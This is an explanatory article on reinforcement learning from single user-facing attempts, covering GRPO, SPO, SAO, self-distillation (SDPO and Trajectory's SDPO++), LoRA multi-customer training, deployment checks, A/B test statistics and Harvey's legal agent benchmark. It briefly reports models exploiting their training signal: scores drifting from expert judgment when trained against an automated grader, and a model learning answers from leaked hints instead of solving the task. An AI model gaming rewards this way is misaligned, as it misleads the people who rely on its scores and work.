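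Agreement between the grader and the expert at the start doesn't establish how useful the criteria are in training. Ye and Benton found that this agreement declined as the model trained against the grader, and that the expert's scores sometimes fell even while they were still positively correlated with the grader's. The decisive test is to train one model on the generated criteria and another on criteria from experts, and have lawyers compare the two models' memos at several points during training. The memos would need to be of similar length, because the lawyers might otherwise favor the model that had learned to write more.

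## How can a model learn from a task that was done only once?

If a grader gives the lease memo 0.83, that could be a poor result for a simple lease or an excellent one for a lease with nine conflicting amendments. A training algorithm therefore needs something to compare the score with to determine whether to reinforce what the model did. Usually, the model attempts the same task several times to provide that comparison, but the lawyer asked for only one memo.

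### How a group of attempts sets the standard

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some form of policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model that chooses what to do). Given a task *x*, the model produces an attempt *y* with probability π(*y* | *x*). Once the attempt has a reward *r*, the algorithm moves the weights by an amount proportional to

(*r* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*).

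The first factor, called the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline *b*, ideally the average reward the current model would get on this task. The second factor is the direction in which the weights have to move to make this attempt more likely. The advantage sets how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one, so an attempt becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

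Training can work without a baseline, but it is noisier. Xu and Ding (2025) explain in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the attempt. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so an equal push on every attempt cancels out.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group of attempts at one task. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, describes it as the algorithm behind most open-source reasoning models. Attempt *i* gets the advantage

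*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model drafts the lease memo eight times. Two drafts pass and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.58. Training on these values makes the two good drafts much more likely and each of the six bad ones a little less likely.

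When the group has only one draft, the mean reward is that draft's own reward. The advantage is therefore *r* − *r* = 0 regardless of the memo's quality, and the model learns nothing.

Groups of eight can have the same problem, because the advantages are also zero when all the attempts succeed or all fail. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of groups. When Xu and Ding trained a model on maths problems with GRPO, the share of attempts in such groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80%. Some systems keep sampling until they have at least one success and one failure. With a success rate of *p*, that takes 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts on average, or about ten when *p* is 0.1.

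Groups are also slow, since the algorithm can't compute the mean until the last attempt finishes. In Xu and Ding's simulation of agents with very uneven running times, collecting 24 attempts took 486 seconds in groups and 112 seconds without them. But the faster method took the first 24 attempts to finish out of 48. A system that always did this would include few long tasks, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

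Trajectory could rerun the lease task seven more times, but Malde said in his conference talk that flaws in a copied environment bias the training, according to AI Engineer. The seven extra memos would also lack the lawyer's reaction, the most valuable part of the original record, so a model would have to score them.

### GS1 and what could replace the group

GS1, Trajectory's research preview for single attempts, stands for Group Size 1, so the algorithm can't use GRPO's formula unchanged. The name describes the data the algorithm accepts but not how it judges an attempt, which could be done in more than one way.

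One option is to estimate the baseline from earlier experience. If the model's estimated success rate on this kind of memo is 0.25, a single success gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a single failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO would give the eight drafts the same numbers before dividing by the standard deviation, which some versions don't do. Another option is to skip the baseline and take the training signal from the content of the feedback, as Trajectory's research did earlier in the year.

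Other research groups have published methods of both kinds. GS1 may resemble one of them or none. A prospective customer should ask Trajectory what replaces the group's mean, because the published methods differ greatly in how they handle a task the model has never seen.

### A running record for each task

Xu and Ding's method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), keeps a record of how the model has done on each training task. The record consists of two numbers, α for successes and β for failures, and the baseline is

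*v* = α / (α + β).

After each attempt, the algorithm multiplies both numbers by a discount factor ρ, then adds the new result to one of them. The more the model's behaviour has changed since it last tried the task, the smaller ρ is, so results from an outdated model lose weight faster.

For example, let α be 2 and β be 6, which gives a baseline of 0.25. If the model now succeeds, the advantage is +0.75. If the model has hardly changed since its last try, ρ is close to 1, the record becomes 3 and 6, and the baseline rises to 0.33. If it has changed enough for ρ to be 0.5, the old record first shrinks to 1 and 3. Adding the success makes it 2 and 3, and the baseline rises to 0.40. The algorithm computes the advantage before it updates the record, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the attempt being scored.

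SPO also uses the record to choose training tasks. It favours those on which the model succeeds about half the time and gives the rest a small chance of selection.

Xu and Ding tested SPO on Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code while solving competition maths problems. They had the model answer each test problem 32 times and counted how often the most common answer was right. The average over five contests was 57.1% before training, 60.4% after GRPO and 63.8% after SPO. But the average accuracy of individual answers was nearly the same, at 55.7% for GRPO and 56.0% for SPO. The second comparison is more relevant here because a lawyer gets one memo, not the consensus of 32. It suggests that SPO does about as well as GRPO without using groups, which is a more modest result than the 3.4-point lead in the first comparison.

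SPO makes one attempt at a time, but it returns to the same tasks repeatedly, and it starts by making eight attempts at every task to fill in the record. When Xu and Ding left out this initial step, the first stage of training was unstable. This is a problem for learning from real use, because a lease that arrives only once has no record and will never build one.

A company could keep one record for all its lease memos, but the baseline would be less accurate. Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of simple leases and 10% of hard ones, and the shared record gives 50% for both. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of the noise in training, is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *b*)², where *p* is the success rate and *b* is the baseline. It is 0.09 with the correct baseline for each kind of lease and 0.25 with the shared one. The updates would still point in the right direction on average, but the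 company would need far more memos to average out the noise.

### Predicting the score from the task itself

A second neural network, called a value model, can provide a more flexible baseline by predicting the final reward from the task and the work so far. It can do this for a lease it has never seen because it has learned from other leases what tends to earn a high reward. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, SAO, on such a model.

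The value model can also divide the credit within an attempt. GRPO gives every word the agent writes in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the one that found the amendment. A value model makes a new prediction at each point. If it predicts 0.25 when the agent finishes a search command and 0.60 when it starts its next action, with the second amendment now in view, the search gets credit for the difference of 0.35. SAO skips over the text the tool returned, because the agent didn't write it and shouldn't get credit or blame for its wording.

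Much of the paper is about avoiding bad predictions, because they lead to bad updates. The value model gets two updates for every one the main model gets, so that it keeps up. Hou and colleagues first train it on a large set of attempts so that it doesn't start from nothing. They also freeze its attention layers, which relate words to each other, because those layers had made its training unstable. Using a value model takes extra memory, since it is usually about as big as the main model.

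One of their experiments is close to Trajectory's situation. A model wrote short texts for simulated users whose taste changed twice during training, among a cute style, a classical one and "chuunibyou", a Japanese term for the grandiose fantasies of young teenagers. Each text got a reward of 1 if another model judged it both good and in the currently favoured style, and 0 otherwise. The writing model had to adapt to each change from single attempts. It adapted quickly with the value model, and more slowly and less completely when the baseline was the average of the last 128 rewards.

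In the slow version, the baseline can become stale. If the model has been succeeding 90% of the time and the users' taste changes, the average stays near 0.9 for a while even though almost everything now fails. A rare text in the new style gets an advantage of only 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, while each failure gets 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The algorithm therefore strongly discourages what the model does now but barely encourages what it should do. With an accurate baseline of 0.1, a success would get +0.9 and a failure −0.1.

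The experiment is easier than real use in one respect. The model's instructions listed the possible styles, so it only had to work out which one was preferred, whereas a law firm's partners don't supply such a list.

### Learning from an older model's work

Product data also poses a second problem, which a baseline doesn't solve. The policy gradient formula assumes that the current model made the attempt, but with weekly updates, a correction that arrives a month late applies to an attempt by a model four versions old. Researchers call such attempts off-policy data.

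A model's weights can also change partway through an attempt during training. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO, trains coding agents on attempts that last up to 300 turns or an hour. The training system loads new weights between an agent's steps, so several versions of the model may contribute to one attempt.

The standard correction is importance weighting. The algorithm multiplies each choice's contribution by the ratio

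*w* = probability under the current model / probability under the model that made the choice.

Suppose the old model opened the amendments in 20% of its attempts and the current one does so in 40%. A hundred old traces will contain about 20 in which the agent opened them and 80 in which it didn't. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each of the 80 gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Since 20 × 2 = 40 and 80 × 0.75 = 60, the weighted traces have the same mix as a hundred new ones.

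This becomes unreliable when the models differ a lot. If the old model did something once in a thousand attempts and the new one does it once in twenty, a single trace counts fifty times, and one unlucky example can outweigh the rest. Algorithms therefore limit the ratio. PPO, the older method that GRPO derives from, stops an update when the model has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, but has no such limit when the model has moved the other way. SAO discards any token (a word or part of a word) whose ratio falls outside a fixed window, whichever direction the advantage favours.

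The table shows the size of the push (*w* times the advantage) under PPO's rule, with a window of 0.8 to 1.2, and under SAO's rule, with the window of 0.7 to 6 that Hou and colleagues used for maths.

| Old probability | Current probability | Ratio *w* | Advantage | Push under PPO's rule | Push under SAO's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.1 | +0.75 | +0.83 | +0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | +0.75 | 0 | +1.50 |
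| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | +0.75 | +0.38 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 | −0.25 | −12.5 | 0 |

The dangerous case is the last row, where a single mild failure produces a push many times larger than any other in the table. PPO's rule allows that push, while SAO's rule discards it but also discards some useful data.

Hou and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights to solve maths problems using Python. Each update used 128 attempts. GRPO made eight attempts at each of 16 problems, while SAO made one attempt at each of 128 problems. The percentages are for two sets of hard competition problems.

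| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| Single attempts, baseline from the problem's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| Standard GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's rule for old data | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO, value model updated only once per step | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |

Most of SAO's lead over standard GRPO comes from how it handles old data. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and adding SAO's rule for old data closed more than two-thirds of the gap on both tests. SAO's remaining 3.8-point lead on AIME is about one question on a thirty-question test. Its remaining lead on fixing real software bugs was similarly small, at 29.8% against 27.0% for the improved GRPO.

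The second row is more worrying for anyone planning to learn from single attempts, because after a long and expensive training run with a simple running average as the baseline, the model performed only about as well as before. Single-attempt learning can match or slightly beat learning from groups, but only with a good value model, and a company with a few hundred traces may not have enough data to train one. The method does work at large scale. Z.AI, where the two lead researchers were interns, used SAO in training GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models that Sequoia recommends.

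To compute the ratio, importance weighting also needs the exact probability that the old model gave each token at the time, which ordinary product logs often lack. A company that has run its product on a closed model for years may have millions of traces without these probabilities. Weighting also can't make up for behaviour the old model never showed. If it never opened an amendment, there is no trace of that behaviour to weight more heavily.

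### The model as its own teacher

The methods so far would reduce a lawyer's comment, such as "the second amendment moved the deadline to March", to a single number. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues found a way to train on the comment itself in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), relies on a language model usually doing better when it is given feedback on what went wrong.

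First, the model does the task as usual. Then the training software runs the same model over the text it has just written, but with the feedback added to its input. In this role the model is the teacher, though it writes nothing new. It only gives the probability of each possible token at each point of the original attempt. The advantage of a token is

*A* = log (probability with the feedback / probability without it).

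Suppose that, where the deadline goes in the memo, the model without feedback gives "June" a probability of 0.70 and "March" 0.10. When it sees the lawyer's comment, it gives them 0.05 and 0.80. The advantage is log(0.05/0.70) ≈ −2.6 for "June" and log(0.80/0.10) ≈ +2.1 for "March". Training then moves the probabilities the model gives without the comment towards those it gives with it. The comment barely changes the probabilities in the paragraph describing the building, so the advantages there are close to zero.

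The method requires no other attempt at the task and no baseline. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote a short Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities differed from the original ones mainly where the function set the end of the range, although nobody had shown the teacher a corrected version.

Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO to train Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems, with feedback such as error messages and failed tests. The model's accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% under GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final result with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO still beat GRPO when they averaged its advantages into one number per attempt, so the richer feedback and the finer division of credit both help.

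These figures slightly overstate how well the method would learn from users, because the model practised on the same problems used in the final evaluation, with half of each problem's tests available during training. On science questions and tool use, where the researchers kept separate questions for testing, the method's lead was smaller, at 70.2% to 66.6%, and GRPO scored higher on some subjects.

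The model also made several attempts at each problem in these experiments, and if one succeeded, the teacher was given it as a sample solution. Accuracy after 60 updates was 48.3% when the teacher was given both error messages and sample solutions, and 39.9% with error messages alone. A product user who only reports a fault provides the equivalent of an error message. Editing the memo comes closer to providing both, because the edited version is itself a solution. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives the teacher an expert's demonstration instead of feedback, which may suit a lawyer's corrected memo better.

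SDPO depends on the teacher being right. Small models are poor at using feedback, and with a 1.5-billion-weight model SDPO did worse than GRPO. A misleading comment will distort the teacher's probabilities wherever it affects them. A thumbs down gives the teacher almost no information, whereas a method with a good baseline can still use it as a failure. Trajectory will receive plenty of both comments and thumbs-downs, which is a reason to combine the methods. Hübotter and colleagues tried a weighted mixture of SDPO and GRPO, which helped their weakest model and slightly hurt the stronger ones.

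The teacher can also drift, because it is the same model being trained. When nothing limited this drift, training eventually collapsed and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Keeping the teacher close to its original version prevented the collapse and raised peak accuracy to 50.6%.

Results on forgetting are mixed. After SDPO training, the average score on unrelated tests dropped from 43.5 to 42.4, a slightly smaller drop than with GRPO. *Denser ≠ Better*, a later paper that tested SDPO in continual post-training, found that it could speed up specialisation but didn't prevent forgetting, and could collapse on material unlike what the model had trained on. A platform that retrains the same model every week would need to check for such losses after each round, because small ones add up.

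### Trajectory's version for long tasks

Hübotter and colleagues used only fresh attempts in their SDPO experiments. Their appendix gives a version for older data that uses importance weights and clipping, but they left off-policy training and long agent tasks for future work. Trajectory's research extends SDPO to single traces that reach training after the model has changed, according to AI Engineer's profile of the company. In June 2026, Malde announced SDPO++, a modified algorithm for long tasks, in a post listed in Backlist's *@rronak_* (2026).

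SDPO suits old traces in one respect, because it computes both sets of probabilities with the current model. If that model has already learned to write "March", the feedback changes little and the advantage is near zero. But the old model still wrote the text leading up to that point. If the old model never opened the amendments and the current model would have opened them on its second step, then correcting the old model's step forty teaches the current model to recover from a situation it no longer gets into.

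Long tasks cause a related problem even with fresh attempts. Malde reported in his talk that training became unstable with models of around 120 billion weights on tasks of 50 to 100 tool calls. Accuracy fluctuated, and the models made more errors in their tool calls. He traced part of this to what he called the "but wait" problem. Once an agent has taken a different route from the teacher's, the teacher favours turning back at every step, and the easiest way to turn back is to write "wait" or "but". The model learns to write these words more and more, until it keeps reconsidering and makes no progress.

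To address this, Trajectory measures how far the probabilities with and without the feedback have diverged at each step, and adjusts how much each step counts in training. If an attempt goes badly wrong early, training concentrates on the first mistake. If it goes wrong and then recovers, the bad stretch counts for less and the model can still learn from the recovery. Malde didn't give the formula for turning divergence into weights, which another group would need to reproduce the method.

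Feedback can also reveal too much. In Malde's example, the hint for a maths problem disclosed that the answer ended in 000, and the model reasoned backwards from 000. Similarly, if the feedback on the lease memo is "the deadline is March", the model might learn to write "March" without looking, and get the next lease wrong. Trajectory has another language model rewrite such hints before training. For a user who can't log in, "the login token has expired" becomes a suggestion to search the logs. The lawyer's comment might become "check whether any amendment changes the deadline". Malde said this rewriting works decently well. Trajectory also tries cutting a hint in half and blending the probabilities from the half and full hints, so that the update doesn't rely too heavily on information the agent won't have.

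The main public result comes from the long professional tasks in Mercor's APEX-Agents test. Mercor (2026) reported that SDPO++ raised the pass rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 5% to 25%, and that the rate was still rising. GRPO struggles at a starting rate of 5% because about two-thirds of its groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Malde said in his talk that the 120-billion-weight model surpassed reinforcement learning on these tasks, but he gave no score for the comparison.

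Mercor (2026) later used reinforcement learning to raise the score of a larger open-weight model, with 397 billion weights, from 16.1% to 27.3% on the same benchmark. The best closed model on Mercor's leaderboard scores 82.4%. SDPO++ produced the bigger gain from a much lower start, but the models differed, so the two results can't show which method is better. A comparison that could would use the same model, tasks and computing budget for both methods, and include a third run with traces that are a few weeks old, as they would be in a customer's product.

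## How are many custom models trained and put into use?

At two bytes per weight, a model with 120 billion weights takes up about 240 gigabytes. If twenty companies each retrained it on their own users' corrections, their models would take up 4.8 terabytes, and every round of training would produce a new version of each. Trajectory avoids this by freezing the original model and training a small add-on for each customer. This makes training and storage much cheaper, though the finished models are still expensive to run.

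### A small correction to a large model

The add-on is a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2022. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. When a list of numbers *x*, representing a word in its context, reaches a matrix *W*, the model computes *Wx* and passes the result on. Ordinary training can change every number in *W*. LoRA leaves *W* as it was and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses

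*W* + *BA*.

Suppose *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million weights. With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns. Together they have

16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 weights,

about 0.4% as many as *W*. *A* squeezes the 8,192 incoming numbers down to 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 8,192. The adapter can therefore shift the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions. A higher rank allows more elaborate changes but takes more memory. Adapters typically come to less than 5% of a model's weights, according to Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *tLoRA*.

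Customers can share a base model because

(*W* + *BA*)*x* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

One copy of *W* can compute the first term for every customer, and each customer's adapter supplies the second. If each adapter for the 120-billion-weight model were also 0.4% of the model's size, it would take up just under a gigabyte, and the base model and twenty adapters would fit in about 260 gigabytes.

LoRA also reduces the memory needed for training. For every weight it changes, a typical set-up stores the weight, its gradient (the direction in which to change it), a more precise copy and two running averages, about 16 bytes in total. Training all 120 billion weights would take 1.9 terabytes, not counting the memory for the text. With LoRA, the frozen model takes 240 gigabytes and the adapter about 8 gigabytes, roughly an eighth as much in total. This is close to the order-of-magnitude saving that Trajectory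 reports.

Adapters are also easy to move because they are small; a rank-1 adapter is a few megabytes. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a set-up in which the training machine sends only the adapter, through ordinary shared storage, to the separate machines that generate attempts.

Sharing works only among customers on the same base model. An adapter is a correction to one particular *W*, so a customer on Nemotron can't share with one on GPT-OSS. Moving to a new base model normally means training the adapter again.

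### Taking turns on one machine

A reinforcement learning job alternates between generating attempts and using them to update the model's weights. The chips used for one step often sit idle until the other finishes. Most training software also runs only one job at a time, and Trajectory says loading a large model and warming up the system can take more than 30 minutes per job.

Trajectory worked with UC Berkeley's Sky Lab and the computing company Anyscale on a system that keeps one base model loaded and runs many LoRA jobs on it. The code is part of SkyRL, a free reinforcement learning library, which added the feature in its July release, version 0.3.0 (SkyRL, 2026).

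The jobs share the frozen model and the running servers. *Multi-LoRA Megatron + Tinker API*, a code change proposed in May by SkyRL developer erictang000 (2026), gives each job its own adapter, gradients, high-precision copy of the weights and running averages. While a job waits, this data stays in the computer's ordinary memory. When its turn comes, the software copies the data onto the graphics chips, does one piece of training and copies the data back before loading the next job's.

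An early version of the software did not keep the jobs fully separate, because it swapped the adapters but not the gradients. If a law firm's job computed its gradient and a shopping company's job then ran, the second gradient overwrote the first. On the law firm's next turn, its adapter would have learned from the shopping company's data, and its own update would have been lost. Google's automated code reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, had flagged possible gradient corruption, and the developer fixed the bug before adding the code to SkyRL.

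A subtler bug involved Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam's running averages start at zero, so it scales them up during a job's first steps by an amount that depends on how many steps the job has taken. But all the jobs shared one step counter. With Adam's usual settings, a job that took its first step just after another job's first step would have changed its weights by about a quarter too little. The developer found the bug because two jobs with identical data gave different results. After the fix, the results matched exactly on a model with 4 billion weights.

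Customers' models don't have to take turns generating attempts. A follow-up change, *Multi-LoRA Megatron + Tinker API RL Training* (erictang000, 2026), has the server register each adapter under its own name, so one batch can contain requests for several customers' models. The operator has to reserve enough room for all the adapters, or the server drops one in the middle of a run and the next request for it fails.

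The agents in these jobs work on temporary virtual computers supplied by Runloop. According to Runloop, Trajectory runs more than 10,000 of these computers at once at busy times and can isolate each customer's from the others'.

### What the 2.81-fold gain measures

Trajectory reported in May that the shared system completed experiments 2.81 times as fast as software that runs one job at a time. The test used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on one machine with Nvidia H200 chips. The model solved school maths problems with a calculator tool and got a reward of 1 only if it submitted the correct answer through a second tool. Its accuracy rose from about 40% to over 90%, whether or not it shared the machine.

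Eight jobs running together took 5,433 seconds, about an hour and a half. Running them in sequence would have taken 2.81 times as long, or about four and a quarter hours. But each job progressed more slowly when run with the others, with the average training step taking 500 seconds instead of 191. The old system would have delivered the first customer's model in about 32 minutes, while the first of the eight shared jobs took almost twice that. Running four jobs together shortened the average wait for a result the most, by a factor of 1.88.

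Each job apparently ran for ten steps. Ten steps of 191 seconds add up to almost exactly an eighth of the total time for running the jobs in sequence, so the comparison seems to leave out start-up time. Including start-up time would favour sharing, especially for large models.

Harder tasks probably reduce the gain. Trajectory also ran two jobs at once with a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model acting as a shop's support agent. Together they finished 1.28 times as fast as in sequence, while each job's steps took 1.57 times as long. This test is closer to what Decagon would need, and its gain was much smaller, though filling idle time with only two jobs could at most have doubled the speed. Both tests used models much smaller than the 120-billion-weight ones in Trajectory's research.

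Another limit of this design is that it trains one adapter at a time. *Training Thousands of LoRA Adapters at Once* (2026), published a few days after Trajectory's report, describes a system that loads many adapters as a single matrix. Also in a stress test on school maths, the system ran 1,536 adapters together on a 35-billion-weight model, with each step taking less than three minutes.

Trajectory's eight jobs were all of the same kind, but real customers' jobs will vary. Li and colleagues studied training adapters of different sizes, with different amounts of data, together in one pass through a shared model. In one pairing, two jobs that processed 0.74 and 1.09 units of work per second separately reached 2.36 together, 29% more than the sum. Another pairing was slower than running the jobs separately. The jobs have to wait for each other at every layer of the model, so a job with a lot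 of work holds up one with little. Spreading the jobs over several machines also adds communication.

tLoRA pairs training jobs that need different resources, usually a small one with a large one, and splits a group if one of its members slows down too much. An older system, which grouped jobs whenever they fit in memory, often did worse than ordinary software training each job separately. tLoRA processed 41% more work than that older system. These results come mostly from a simulated cluster of 128 chips, using speeds measured on 12 real chips, and from models with 8 billion weights.

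SkyRL avoids the waiting at every layer because its adapters take turns in training, but one customer can still have to wait for another. A legal job with hundred-step traces will occupy the chips for longer than a support job with five-step traces, and the support company has to wait. Trajectory would need a rule for how long one customer's job may delay another's.

### From an adapter to a live product

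Training produces a new adapter file, and Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* explains how Trajectory then makes it available to users. Baseten runs AI models for other companies and now also competes with Trajectory by selling training tools. In May 2026, deploying an adapter took about an hour, not counting training.

Software first merges the adapter into the base model by computing *W* + *BA* and saving the result as an ordinary model. The way modern models store their weights can complicate this step. Some combine several matrices into one, so the software has to add *BA* to the right part. Others split the work among many sub-networks, called experts, and the software has to merge each expert's adapter separately.

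Merging an adapter into compressed weights is particularly easy to get wrong. One common format, MXFP4, uses four bits per weight and a scale shared by a block of weights. It can represent 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the scale, but nothing in between. If the adapter moves a weight from 1 to 1.1 times the scale and the software rounds the result back to MXFP4, the weight returns to 1. A careless merge could therefore erase much of a week's training without producing an error message.

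Baseten's software then packages the merged model with the code and settings it needs, and checks that the model works with the techniques that speed up the live service. One of these is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the draft model predicts four tokens at a time and each has an 80% chance of being right, the main model produces about 3.4 tokens per check. If retraining changes the main model enough to lower that chance to 60%, it produces about 2.3. The text is as good as before but arrives more slowly, so Baseten wants to train a new draft model with every update.

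Baseten splits live traffic between the old and new versions of a model and promotes the new one only if the results support it. For every request, it logs which version answered, when that version went live and which training run produced it.

These checks matter more here than in ordinary software because the live model's output becomes the next round's training data. If an adapter learns to open every amendment to a lease but a bad merge loses that change, the agent will keep missing amendments and lawyers will keep correcting it. Trajectory's software would treat these corrections as failures of the new adapter and train it harder on something it can already do. The comparison on live traffic would also make a good adapter look useless.

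Importance weighting also goes wrong, because it relies on the probabilities that the live model gave at the time. If a broken merge was answering users but the software recalculates these probabilities from the intact adapter, it will give the attempts the wrong weights. Engineers can check for this by running the same text through the merged model and through the base model with its adapter attached, since the two should give nearly the same probabilities. If a fault still gets through, they can use the log to find the affected traces and discard them.

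Merging also gives up the main advantage of LoRA, because each merged model is a full-sized copy. Merged versions of the 120-billion-weight model for twenty customers would again take up 4.8 terabytes, and a small customer would be paying for chips that sat idle most of the night. Baseten merged for correctness, and planned to move to one base model with an adapter chosen for each request.

Baseten has gone part of the way with Loops, its own training product. Its *deploy checkpoints* describes a server that runs the base model with the adapter loaded, and Baseten charges for the chip as long as the server is live. Competitors promise more speed. Fireworks AI, for example, advertises one-click deployment that makes a model "live in seconds". This is a marketing claim, but skipping the merge and sending only a small file should save most of the hour.

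### How much an hour of traffic can show

Baseten wrote that training produced new versions every hour, while WIRED reported in the same month that customers' models changed about once a week. Both may be right if most of the hourly versions were experiments. According to AI Engineer, updates go through the customer's own tests and approval process before they reach production. A person who has to approve 24 new models a day won't review each one carefully.

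Even with instant deployment, someone has to find out whether the new version is better. Suppose users accept 70% of an agent's work and an update raises this to 72%. A common shortcut for the number of sessions each version needs is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the starting rate and *d* is the improvement. Here that gives 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.02² = 8,400. (The full formula gives about 8,080.) With that many sessions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The two versions together need 16,800 sessions.

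| Rise in acceptance | Sessions per version | Time at 500 sessions a day | Time at 20,000 a day | Time at 20,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 72% | 8,400 | 34 days | 20 hours | 50 minutes |
| 70% to 75% | 1,344 | 5 days | 3 hours | 8 minutes |
| 70% to 80% | 336 | 32 hours | 48 minutes | 2 minutes |

A busy consumer product could test small improvements every hour, but a legal product with 500 sessions a day would struggle to do so even every month. In an hour, each of the two versions being compared would handle about ten sessions, and luck alone would typically move the gap between them by about 20 percentage points. If the company promoted whichever version was ahead, it would choose the better one about 54% of the time.

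Frequent testing also produces false successes. Suppose a company tested a new version every hour, using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and none of the versions made any difference. About four times a week, it would still conclude that the new version was better.

These estimates are optimistic because they treat every session as independent. Fifty lawyers with ten sessions each provide less information than 500 lawyers with one session each. An hourly comparison would also end before users had undone most of the work they had accepted too soon.

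Running both versions on the same saved tasks is much more efficient. If the new version fixes 50 out of 1,000 tasks and breaks 30, the improvement is again two points, and two equally good versions would show a gap that large only about 2.5% of the time. The company needs a reliable grader and tasks that still resemble what users ask for. It also has to keep those tasks out of training, or the model's test scores will rise without it getting better at the job.

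A small company could use such a test to approve each update and measure the effect on users less often, for instance by keeping some of its traffic on a version from two months ago. Eight weekly updates that each added 0.6 points would be impossible to verify one at a time, but together they would add almost five points. A product with 500 sessions a day could detect that gain in about a week if it split its traffic evenly between the old and current versions.

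## How well do the models Trajectory has trained perform?

Most of the public evidence about Trajectory's models comes from the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), a test that Harvey released in May 2026. In June, Trajectory reported that it had trained an open-weight model to fully complete 5.8% of LAB tasks, up from 0%. Even the best closed model in Harvey's first round of testing, Claude Opus 4.7, completed only 7.1%, according to *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026).

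### What LAB asks for

The same three Harvey researchers introduced the test in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). It has about 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. For each task, the agent gets a folder of documents and an instruction of about fifty words, written the way a partner would assign work to a junior lawyer. The agent has to decide which documents matter, read them and produce a finished document, such as a memo.

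One task concerns the $458 million sale of a fictional software company. Some of the company's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which affect the contract if the company gets a new owner. The agent has to search eight major contracts and various other files for these provisions, rate the risk each one poses to the sale, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion is whether the memo mentions that a licence stops being exclusive after a change of control, and another is whether it totals the financial exposure.

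Harvey took real matters handled by practising lawyers and broke them into tasks that a junior lawyer might get. The full set has more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task, and language models check them one at a time. Harvey lists Trajectory as a contributor to the benchmark, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and more than a dozen others.

LAB's main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the terms of the deal. The argument is convincing for risks but less so for formatting, which the rubrics also cover. A lawyer who would check everything anyway could save hours with a memo that met 58 of 60 criteria. The all-pass rate is therefore closer to a measure of how often an agent could work unsupervised, while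 the share of criteria passed is a better measure of its value as an assistant.

### Why so few tasks pass

Failures compound much faster over 60 criteria than over the lease memo's six. If a model passed each criterion 94.1% of the time, independently, it would complete

0.941⁶⁰ ≈ 2.6%

of its tasks. At 99% per criterion it would complete 55%.

Real models complete more tasks than this calculation suggests. In *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a leaderboard from the independent testing company Vals AI, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 94.6% of criteria. If its failures were independent of one another, it would complete 3.6% of tasks, but it completed 16.25%.

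The reason is that failures cluster in certain tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, and one mistake can fail many criteria at once. An agent that never opens a contract will miss most of the criteria about that contract, and one that forgets to save its memo fails the whole rubric. If a model passes 98% of criteria on half the tasks and 91.2% on the other half, the average is still 94.6%, but the model now completes about 15% of tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half.

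One score can therefore rise with little or no change in the other. If training turns very bad memos into mediocre ones, the model passes many more criteria but completes no more tasks. Fixing the last error in a nearly perfect memo adds a completed task but barely raises the share of criteria passed.

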